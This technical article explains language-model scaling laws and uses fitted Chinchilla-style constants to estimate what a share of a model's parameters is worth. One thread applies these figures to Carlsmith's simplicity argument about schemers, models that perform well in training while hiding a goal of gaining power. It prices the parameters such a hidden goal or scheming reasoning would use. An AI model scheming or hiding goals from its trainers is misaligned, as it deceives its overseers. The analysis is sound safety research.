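# What a parameter is worth in a frontier language model: estimates from fitted scaling laws

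## What are scaling laws, and why ask what a parameter is worth?

A scaling law for language models is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text in its training data. Researchers train many small models, measure their errors, fit a curve to the measurements and extend it to predict how a much larger model would perform. Developers rely on these curves because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they must choose its size and amount of data beforehand. Researchers can also use the curve's slope to estimate the value of parameters, measured by how much worse a model would predict text if some of them were used for something else. This estimate is relevant to a debate in AI safety about whether training could produce a model with a hidden motive, because such a motive would also take up parameters.

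### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, mostly weights that multiply its internal signals. Training repeatedly changes these numbers in small steps so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The number of parameters is usually written N, and the number of training tokens D.

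The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, L, which is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the right tokens falls by about 1%.

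No model can bring the loss to zero, because even an ideal reader could not fully predict text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives an exact identity in which the cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the divergence between the true distribution of next tokens and the model's. A better model reduces the divergence but cannot change the entropy. This entropy is the irreducible loss, E. Its true value is unknown, so researchers estimate it as one of the constants in the fit.

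### Power laws

Most scaling laws build on the power law, a relation of the form y = ax^b. Doubling x multiplies y by the same factor whatever the starting point, and the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found power laws for transformers, the network design behind most large language models. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, each doubling of the parameter count N multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

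If every doubling of the parameter count lowers the loss by 5%, a single parameter is worth much less in a large model than in a small one. Going from one billion parameters to two billion takes a billion new parameters, while going from 100 billion to 200 billion takes a hundred times as many for the same 5% reduction. Any estimate of what a parameter is worth therefore has to specify N.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that, for a fixed N, the loss depended only weakly on the network's shape (how many layers it has and how wide they are). We need a result like this to talk sensibly about what a parameter is worth without specifying which parameter. But parameters are only roughly interchangeable. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, and 3% is not negligible compared with the 5% reduction from doubling N.

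Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law in which the loss keeps falling toward zero. They knew that the loss must flatten out eventually, since the entropy of natural language is not zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in the models they had.

### The additive form

Two years later a group at DeepMind put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula

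L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, E, α and β are constants that one fits to experiments. Here E stands for the loss of an ideal predictor, which is the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the further loss that a transformer with N parameters would suffer even after perfect training, because no setting of N parameters reproduces the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) has handy names for the two reducible parts, "undercapacity" and "undertraining". If D grew without limit the undertraining would vanish and the model would sit at E + A/N^α, where more text could not help it.

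Only part of the formula's derivation is a proof. Hoffmann and colleagues consider three predictors: the ideal one, the best transformer of size N, and the transformer actually obtained from a single pass over D tokens. By definition, the actual transformer's loss is the ideal loss, plus the gap between the ideal predictor and the best transformer, plus the gap between the best transformer and the actual one. The derivation then assumes that both gaps shrink as power laws. This has some support from theory, which suggested exponents of one half in simplified settings, but the fitted exponents were lower. The derivation also assumes that the second gap depends only on D. Both transformers have N parameters, so the definitions allow N to affect this gap too, but Hoffmann and colleagues excluded that on the ground that the training method's convergence rate should not depend on the number of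 dimensions.

Recent work disputes that exclusion. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) describe the additive form as widely used but report that the effects of N and D interact in two large grids of training runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) starts from the additive form and moves to a coupled one, in which the effect of N depends on D. Kaplan and colleagues' law for N and D together was already coupled. The additive form is still the natural starting point because it isolates the contribution of parameters in one term.

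### How researchers fit the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. The fit uses only each run's N, D and final loss. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, normally falls over the course of a run, and they planned each run's schedule to end when the run did. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was meant to end at that point, so intermediate readings from long runs would make short training look worse than it is.

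To fit the formula to the table of runs, one starts with trial values for the five constants and computes a predicted loss for every run. The difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, which is close to the percentage error, then goes into the Huber loss. This penalty function, which is unrelated to the language model's own loss, grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few outliers cannot pull the whole curve towards them. Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold between small and large errors at 0.001, or about a tenth of a percent. They found that with higher thresholds the curve followed the low-compute runs too closely and predicted the high-compute runs badly.

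A numerical routine, L-BFGS, then adjusts the constants until the total penalty stops falling. Depending on where it starts, the routine can stop at a penalty that is not the lowest possible, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. *Parcae* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, uses the same method with 500 random starting points instead of the grid.

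Fitting finds the best constants for a formula chosen in advance, but it doesn't show that the formula holds beyond the range of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their extrapolation. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted from their fits that the same computation would have been better used to train a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters on far more text. They trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, including MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

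This is good evidence about how to divide a budget, but weaker evidence about what a parameter is worth, because N, D and the optimiser all changed between the two models, and no comparison at that scale changed N alone.

### Three studies and two disagreements

The 2020 and 2022 studies gave conflicting advice. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both by about the same factor, a little over three. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the conflict to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These tables are a negligible share of a very large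 model's parameters but about half the total in a model with some ten million other parameters, and many of the models in the 2020 study were small. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla-type models at those sizes and counted parameters as the 2020 study had, they got something close to its advice.

The other disagreement is about the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, checked the 2022 fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They read the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, stored as a vector graphic, to reconstruct the size, computation and loss of 240 runs. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to a precision of about 0.01. They fitted the same additive form and got noticeably different constants, partly because the optimiser behind the original fit had stopped too early.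 Their constants imply a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70. Both sets are still used, and Pearce and Song report their results with each.

### Why the slope matters: freed parameters

People who fit scaling laws mostly want to know how large a model to build. The interest in what a small share of its parameters contributes comes from work on AI scheming. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training might produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a long-term strategy to gain power for itself or for other AIs. Some arguments on this question are about simplicity. If training favors simple algorithms, then the likelihood of getting a schemer depends partly on whether it is simpler or more complicated than a model without such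 a strategy.

Simplicity can mean several things here. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose arguments Carlsmith discusses, uses it to mean the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm as ordinary code. Carlsmith often prefers what he calls parameter simplicity, which is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He admits that it is unclear how to measure this, but training certainly has to allocate parameters. Training might favour simpler algorithms because an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that raises the model's score in training. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to think that training selects for simplicity.

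People often use the argument as a reason to expect schemers. A great many different goals could motivate scheming, so training has many chances to find a simple one, whereas a well-behaved model needs a particular, perhaps complicated goal, such as being honest and helpful. Carlsmith grants that schemers can probably have simpler goals, then tries to estimate how many parameters this could save. If a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1% of its capacity, or ten billion parameters, to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept gets at most a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

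Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand what its trainers reward. Models with different goals could still differ in how many parameters they use to turn a concept they already have into a goal. Following Hubinger, Carlsmith pictures this as a pointer to an entry in a list of concepts. If the list had 2^50 entries, 50 bits would be enough to label each one, and at one parameter per bit an average pointer would need no more than 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, even with a generous list of roughly a thousand concepts for every parameter. Carlsmith does not rely on this picture and expects the details to be tricky, but he uses the figures to illustrate why differences between goals look tiny when measured in parameters.

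Carlsmith points out, though, that besides having goals, a schemer has to reason about why a high score serves its ends and about when to defect, and that this extra reasoning might need parameters of its own. If so, the argument from freed parameters counts against schemers. His best guess is that a direct comparison does favour non-schemers because of the additional reasoning. He doesn't estimate how many parameters that reasoning would take, but it could plausibly be far more than a pointer needs.

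All of these figures are counts of parameters. To judge whether a count is large or small for training, we have to convert it into a change in loss, the quantity that training reduces, and a scaling law gives a rate for that conversion. The rate applies to text prediction, which is what the curves measure, whereas Carlsmith's argument concerns reward in training more generally. The same rate applies to anything parameters might do without lowering the training loss, such as implementing a hidden policy. The question is how much the loss rises if a fraction f of a model's N parameters serves such a second function, leaving (1 − f)N to predict text.

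## How is the loss from diverting parameters calculated, and what does it come to?

In the additive form, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, only the middle term contains N. We can therefore find how the loss responds to parameters by differentiating A/N^α alone. The derivative with respect to N is −αA/N^(α+1), so one more parameter lowers the loss by αA/N^(α+1) nats. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters this is an extremely small number, and the question concerns shares of a model anyway. It is more convenient to differentiate with respect to the natural logarithm of N, because a small change in ln N equals a proportional change in N. With the sign reversed to make it positive, the result is the parameter sensitivity, S_N:

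S_N = −∂L/∂(ln N) = αA/N^α

Removing 1% of the parameters raises the loss by roughly S_N/100. S_N equals α times the undercapacity term A/N^α, which makes it about a third of that term in the fits used below.

### The exact cost of a diverted fraction

To get the cost of diverting a fraction f of the parameters, we put (1 − f)N into the formula in place of N and subtract the original loss. The other two terms cancel:

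ΔL = A/((1 − f)N)^α − A/N^α = (A/N^α)[(1 − f)^(−α) − 1]

For small f, the bracket is close to αf, so the full expression reduces to the simple rule ΔL ≈ f × S_N. The rule underestimates the increase in loss by a proportion of about (1 + α)f/2, which is less than 1% at f = 1% and about 7% at f = 10%. At f = 50% it underestimates the increase by more than a third, so large diversions need the full expression.

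Because E cancels, we can calculate the loss from diverting parameters without knowing the entropy of text, which helps because the two published fits of the same experiments disagree about E by 0.12 nats. In the additive form D cancels too, so diverting 1% of a model's parameters raises the loss by the same number of nats whether the model trained on a hundred billion tokens or ten trillion. This is a consequence of the formula, not an observation, and it doesn't hold in coupled forms.

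The calculation assumes that a model with a diverted fraction f predicts text exactly as well as a separate model that had (1 − f)N parameters from the start and trained on the same D tokens. This requires that the diverted parameters neither help nor harm prediction, and that the remaining parameters become as useful as they would in a smaller network. The second condition is plausible if the diversion happens early in training, but less so if it happens near the end, when prediction already depends on all N parameters. On the other hand, the diverted parameters might have been contributing very little, in which case the loss would rise less than the formula predicts.

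The fraction f is the share of capacity that prediction loses. It can be much smaller than the share of parameters that the second function uses, because the same parameter can serve both. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, thinks it is plausible that training could turn a concept into a goal largely by repurposing the parameters that already represent the concept. Those parameters would still help prediction, so they would add little or nothing to f.

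Working with proportions also makes the result less sensitive to how one counts parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts listed for the DeepMind models differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They also considered the case where every count is wrong by the same factor c. The fit would then multiply A by c^α and leave α almost unchanged. A/N^α and S_N would therefore stay the same, provided that one counted the new model's parameters in the same way. Otherwise, a 15% mismatch in N would change S_N by only about 5%.

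### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta published both of the numbers we need. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives them as 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, so N is clearly the full 405 billion.

There are two candidate sets of constants. The original set is A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7, β = 0.2849 and E = 1.6934. Besiroglu and colleagues found these values in comments in the 2022 paper's source file, where they are given more precisely than in the body of the paper. Their own fit gave the Epoch constants, which are A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172.

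The extra decimal places matter because the exponents apply to very large numbers. Rounding the original β to 0.28, as the 2022 paper does, would raise the data term for 15.6 trillion tokens by about 16%. Rounding α to 0.34 would lower the parameter term by only 2%.

With the original constants, 405 billion raised to the power 0.3392 is about 8,655, and dividing 406.4 by that gives 0.0470. With the Epoch constants, the corresponding figures are about 10,890 and 0.0443. Multiplying each quotient by its α gives S_N.

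| Llama 3.1 405B, in nats | Original constants | Epoch constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Undercapacity, A/N^α | 0.0470 | 0.0443 |
| Undertraining, B/D^β | 0.0716 | 0.0311 |
| Total loss | 1.812 | 1.893 |
| Parameter sensitivity, S_N | 0.0159 | 0.0154 |

Diverting 1% of this model's parameters, or about four billion, would therefore raise the loss by 0.00016 nats with either set of constants. The total loss is between 1.8 and 1.9 nats. Diverting 10% would raise it by about 0.0017 nats, and diverting half would raise it by about 0.012. A rise of 0.00016 nats lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens by 0.016%, and diverting half the parameters lowers it by 1.2%.

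Diverting a few percent of the parameters raises the loss only slightly because the whole undercapacity term is small. According to the fits, a model with infinitely many parameters, trained on the same text, would improve on Llama's loss by less than 0.05 nats, or roughly 2.5%.

The totals in the table describe a model of Llama 3's size and training length built the way DeepMind built its own, so Meta's own measurements would differ. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer and the mixture of training text. The constants describe DeepMind's text and tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and Meta trained it on a different mixture of text, with a quarter of the tokens from mathematics and reasoning and 17% from code.

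The calculation also extrapolates a long way. Llama 3.1 405B has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest model behind the fits, and it trained on about 30 times as many tokens as the longest run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the additive form extrapolates. The form described the DeepMind runs well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to those that used less compute, it predicted the rest less well, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. These errors are in the predicted loss, and a curve can sit too high or too low and still have about the right slope. But the 0.00016 nats comes from a smooth curve, and nobody has measured it as a difference between two runs. It is also some sixty times smaller than the 0.01 nats to which Besiroglu and colleagues could recover individual losses.

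### Other model sizes and much smaller fractions

The same expression gives the cost for dense models of any size. No token count appears in the table, since D cancels.

| Parameters | Constants | S_N | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | original | 0.0289 | 0.000029 | 0.000291 | 0.00310 | 0.0226 |
| 70 billion | Epoch | 0.0283 | 0.000028 | 0.000285 | 0.00304 | 0.0222 |
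| 405 billion | original | 0.0159 | 0.000016 | 0.000160 | 0.00171 | 0.0124 |
| 405 billion | Epoch | 0.0154 | 0.000015 | 0.000155 | 0.00165 | 0.0121 |
| 1 trillion | original | 0.0117 | 0.000012 | 0.000118 | 0.00126 | 0.0092 |
| 1 trillion | Epoch | 0.0112 | 0.000011 | 0.000113 | 0.00121 | 0.0088 |

(Costs in nats per token.)

Each doubling of N lowers S_N by about 21%. Between 70 billion and a trillion parameters, the loss added by diverting a given percentage of the parameters falls by a factor of about 2.5. The loss added by diverting a fixed number of parameters falls much faster. If a second function needs a billion parameters regardless of model size, it takes 1.4% of the smaller model and 0.1% of the larger one, and the loss it adds falls by a factor of about 36.

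In Carlsmith's simplicity argument, a goal that saves a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model frees one millionth of the model. Multiplying that fraction by an S_N of about 0.0115 gives a loss difference of 1.1 to 1.2 × 10^−8 nats. The 50 parameters he allows for a pointer to a concept come to roughly 6 × 10^−13 nats.

Elsewhere Carlsmith compares saving a millionth of the parameters with the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. He imagines a network of 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input, and a schemer that spends at least ten of them deciding to do well in training. That is around 0.1% of the computation, and he doubts that saving 0.0001% of the parameters could outweigh it. He invites readers who know more about network architectures to attempt a more rigorous version.

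A scaling law has no term for serial steps, but it can give a partial estimate of the effect of losing them. Ten steps out of 10,000 is about the work of one layer in 1,000, and one layer holds about 0.1% of the parameters. If losing the use of a layer raises the loss as much as losing its parameters, the increase is about 0.000011 nats, based on the table. This is a thousand times the figure for the simpler goal. That factor is the ratio of the two fractions, so it doesn't depend on the constants, but it assumes that depth matters only through the parameters it holds, which is only roughly true.

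### Measuring the cost in tokens

A hundred-thousandth of a nat means little to most people. A developer would more naturally ask how much extra training would make up for the lost parameters. To answer this we need the data sensitivity, S_D, which follows from the third term in the same way that S_N follows from the second:

S_D = −∂L/∂(ln D) = βB/D^β

An increase of 1% in training tokens lowers the loss by about one hundredth of S_D. Suppose now that a model diverts a fraction f of its parameters and its developer trains it on (1 + x)D tokens to bring the loss back to where it was. Then the gain from the extra tokens has to equal ΔL:

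B/D^β − B/((1 + x)D)^β = ΔL

The solution is x = (1 − ΔL × D^β/B)^(−1/β) − 1. For small f it simplifies to

x ≈ f × S_N/S_D

This is the token-equivalent cost. The hardware still has to process the diverted parameters, so each token takes as much computation as before. The total computation needed for training therefore increases by the same proportion as the number of tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, S_D is 0.0204 nats with the original constants and 0.0114 with the Epoch constants, so the ratio S_N/S_D is 0.78 and 1.35 respectively. Making up for diverting 1% of the parameters would therefore take 0.8% or 1.4% more tokens, which is about 120 or 210 billion. Offsetting a loss increase of only 0.00016 nats takes this many tokens because extra tokens also reduce the loss very little at this scale.

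For large diversions, the number of extra tokens needed to compensate grows much faster than f. If the model lost half its parameters, the original constants imply that it would need about twice as many tokens, and the Epoch constants imply 3.8 times as many. Beyond some point no amount of text would be enough, because unlimited data can remove only the undertraining term, B/D^β. If ΔL exceeds that term, the equation for x has no solution. With the Epoch constants, Llama 3.1 405B reaches that point when it loses about 78% of its parameters.

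### Why the exchange rate is one to one at the compute optimum

We should expect a ratio near 1 for this model because of how Meta chose its size. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter. With C fixed, a developer can train a larger model or use more tokens. The combination that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

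Taking logarithms of the budget gives ln N + ln D = ln(C/6), which is constant. If a developer raises ln N by a small amount ε, then ln D has to fall by ε. The larger model lowers the loss by ε × S_N, and the missing tokens raise it by ε × S_D. If S_N were larger than S_D, the developer could lower the loss by making the model bigger, and if it were smaller, by making the model smaller. Neither change can help at the optimum, so

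S_N = S_D

Pearce and Song reach the same condition by substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss, differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero. Their expression for the best N rearranges to αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The argument from logarithms, however, holds for any smooth function of N and D, not just the additive form, as long as compute is proportional to their product.

In a compute-optimal model, then, diverting 1% of the parameters raises the loss by about as much as cutting training compute by 1%. To first order, it doesn't matter whether the lost compute would have gone into a bigger model or more tokens, because at the optimum a 1% increase in either lowers the loss by the same amount.

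The additive form lets us say how large the common value is. If αA/N^α and βB/D^β are equal, a little algebra gives

S_N = S_D = αβ/(α + β) × (L − E)

The factor αβ/(α + β) is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the Epoch constants. So if a compute-optimal model has 1% fewer parameters, there is a rise of somewhat less than 0.2% in its reducible loss, the part of the loss that more parameters and data could remove.

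One parameter is a fraction 1/N of the model, and at the optimum it is worth the same fraction of the training tokens, or D/N tokens. This is also the number of tokens the model trained on per parameter. By the first of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the optimum, a trillion-parameter model should train on 21.2 trillion tokens, so each of its parameters is worth about 21 training tokens. In such a model, Carlsmith's million parameters are worth about 21 million tokens, and his 50-parameter pointer is worth about a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text.

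### Why the two fits fall on opposite sides of 1

The two sets of constants give nearly the same value for parameters in Llama 3.1 405B, with S_N at 0.0159 and 0.0154. For tokens, one value of S_D is almost twice the other, because the refit changed B and β far more than A and α. With its larger β, the Epoch curve for data falls more steeply, so most of the benefit of data has been gained by 15.6 trillion tokens and further tokens are worth less.

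The ratio S_N/S_D is above 1 when a model has trained on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, and below 1 when it has trained on fewer. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter. For a model of that size, the optimum is about 17 tokens per parameter under the Epoch constants and about 92 under the original constants. The Epoch fit therefore implies that Meta used too many tokens for the model's size, while the original fit implies that it used too few. With the same compute, the optimal model would have about 620 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens under the Epoch constants, or about 270 billion parameters and 23 trillion tokens under the original constants.

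Instead of relying on either, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at a series of fixed compute budgets, found the best size at each budget and extended the trend, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta built. The method estimates where S_N and S_D are equal without estimating either of them. If Meta was right about its own data and architecture, the true ratio for this model is close to 1, and a 1% diversion would have been equivalent to losing about 1% of the compute.

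Meta's researchers also observed that when they plotted loss against model size at a fixed budget, the curve became flatter around its minimum as the budget grew. They concluded that the exact size of the flagship hardly mattered. Parameters still matter, because the curve is flat only when they are traded for tokens. A developer who makes the model 10% smaller at a fixed budget can train it on about 10% more tokens, and near the optimum the two effects almost cancel. Diverting 10% of the parameters brings no extra tokens. At the optimum that the Epoch constants give for Llama's budget, changing the size by 10% raises the loss by about 0.00005 nats if the tokens change to match, while diverting 10% of the parameters raises it by 0.0014 nats, about thirty times as much.

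The additive form also predicts the flattening. The curvature at the minimum with respect to ln N is (α + β) times the common value of S_N and S_D, and that value shrinks as budgets grow.

### Over-trained models

Many developers deliberately depart from the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately over-trained for this reason. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* when over-training reduces total compute. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to run two trillion tokens through it. Training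 a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead would save 17% of the total compute.

Llama 3's smallest model is an extreme case of over-training, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, or some 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its S_N is 0.060 nats with both sets of constants, so diverting 1% of its parameters raises the loss by 0.0006 nats. This is about four times the increase for the 405-billion-parameter model, and only because the model is smaller, since over-training has no effect on S_N in the additive form. It lowers S_D instead, because the model has already had most of the benefit that data can bring. The table shows how this changes the exchange rate, with DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla for comparison.

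| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | S_N/S_D, original | S_N/S_D, Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Gopher would have needed about a third of a percent more tokens to make up for losing 1% of its parameters. For the same percentage loss, the 8-billion-parameter Llama would need 3.0% more tokens with the original constants and 5.4% more, or about 800 billion tokens, with the Epoch constants. One parameter in this Llama model is worth several thousand tokens, compared with a few dozen in the 405-billion-parameter model.

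If 10% of its parameters were diverted (f = 10%), the small model would need 39% or 87% more tokens to compensate, depending on the constants. With the Epoch constants, no amount of text could compensate for diverting more than about 38% of its parameters. A second function of a given size therefore has the largest effect, by either measure, in a small model trained for a long time.

Another source of uncertainty in the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model is that the DeepMind runs behind both sets of constants rarely went beyond about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters, at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, but the additive form, when fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, overestimated how much extra data would help in the longer runs. The same error here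 would make S_D too high and the token equivalent of the loss too low.

With their published constants from the shorter runs, S_D is about 0.065 nats and S_N/S_D about 1.4 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. With the constants from all 47 models, S_D falls to about 0.023 nats and the ratio rises to 4.4. The second ratio is within the range of 2.9 to 5.2 from the DeepMind data, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that parameters are worth several times as much as tokens in such a model. The exact multiple is less certain, because even the fit to all the runs did not match the longest runs of the smallest model.

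## How much does the estimate move when the same formula is refitted?

The original and Epoch constants give almost the same value for parameters in Llama 3.1 405B, with S_N at 0.0159 and 0.0154 nats, but both sets come from fits to the same DeepMind experiments. Fits of the additive form to other models, other text and much longer training runs give values of S_N from 0.005 to 0.069 nats at 405 billion parameters.

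### What went wrong in the 2022 fit

Part of the misfit came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the printed formula predict losses that are too high. Besiroglu and colleagues measured the quality of each fit by its log-likelihood, which is higher when the observed losses are more probable under the formula. On 240 reconstructed runs, the log-likelihood was 562 for the printed constants, 838 for the unrounded constants and 880 for their own refit. Restoring the decimals removed most of the misfit, but the remaining gap of 42 is far too large to be due to chance.

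That gap arose because the optimiser stopped before it reached the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber penalty over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes the penalty and its slope hundreds of times smaller, and a routine like L-BFGS stops when the improvement or slope becomes very small. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed this explanation.

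Early stopping also made the error bars too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the runs, with repeats allowed, and refitting the formula to see how much the constants vary. The optimiser barely moved from its starting point, so the refits nearly all agreed. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent β/(α + β), which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about fifty times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs.

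The interval stays wide when the losses are read more precisely. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recovered 115 runs from another chart in the 2022 paper, one that shows the loss on an axis rather than a colour scale. They refitted the formula and got an interval 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the constants already found. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) starts its bootstrap refits the same way. This should do little harm if the optimiser runs until it converges, but an optimiser that stops early will barely move from a starting point that already fits well.

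### Why the parameter term hardly moved

Besiroglu and colleagues tested each constant separately. E and β differed significantly from the original values, with p-values of about 3 in a million and 1 in 10,000. A, B and α did not differ significantly.

The refit in effect moved loss from the data term into E. At 20 billion tokens, well within the range of the experiments, the Epoch constants make the data term 0.12 nats smaller than the original constants do, and E 0.12 nats larger. The total stays the same, so we can't use runs of about this length to choose between the two fits. Videau and colleagues say E is generally hard to estimate in scaling laws because the other coefficients shift to offset it.

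For a model with a billion parameters, refitting barely changes the parameter term, which is 0.360 nats with the original constants and 0.357 with the Epoch constants. At 405 billion parameters, the Epoch fit's higher A and higher α nearly cancel, and S_N is 3% lower.

Adding five more runs changes the data term again. Besiroglu and colleagues had left out these runs, which have extremely few tokens per parameter, because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. With all 245 runs, β rises from 0.366 to 0.452 and B rises from about 2,000 to about 12,500, though the standard error of the new B is over 60,000. For Llama 3.1 405B, this cuts the data sensitivity S_D from 0.0114 to 0.0062 nats. S_N is 0.0158 nats, between the two earlier values.

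### The statistical error in S_N

In the refit without those five runs, the standard error is 124.58 for A and 0.02 for α. To see what these imply for S_N, we can write its formula in logarithms, as ln S_N = ln α + ln A − α ln N. For small errors this gives

ΔS_N/S_N ≈ ΔA/A − (ln N − 1/α)Δα

At 405 billion parameters the bracket is about 23.9, so shifting A by one standard error changes S_N by 26%, and shifting α by one standard error changes it by 48%. If the two errors were independent, the combined error would be 54%, and S_N would be 0.015 ± 0.008.

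The fitted values of A and α are strongly correlated. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, refitted the additive form to their training runs, leaving out one run each time. The fitted pairs of A and α scattered widely, but they lay along a curve on which A/N^α is constant. The data determine the value of this parameter term for models of the sizes trained, but many combinations of A and α give the same value. A refit that raises α also raises A, and these two changes move S_N in opposite directions.

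If the correlation were perfect, the error would be 22%, the difference between 48% and 26%. The same calculation gives 11% for the refit with all 245 runs, which reports the error in α to more digits (0.0178). Calculating the error exactly requires the covariance of A and α. Besiroglu and colleagues computed a covariance matrix from 4,000 bootstrap refits for their significance tests, but their paper lists only the individual standard errors.

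A different calculation gives an error of similar size. Suppose the DeepMind runs determined the parameter term exactly at a billion parameters, near the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale. An error of 0.02 in α would then tilt the curve around that point and change S_N at 405 billion by only 6%. The parameter term at a billion is also uncertain, because it can trade off against E. If the term absorbed E's full standard error of 0.03 nats, it would change by 8%. A standard error of 10% to 20% for S_N seems realistic, as long as the additive form holds up to 405 billion parameters.

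Standard errors describe only the fits close to the best one, and fits further away can be nearly as good. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual fitting procedure to four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute predicted to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

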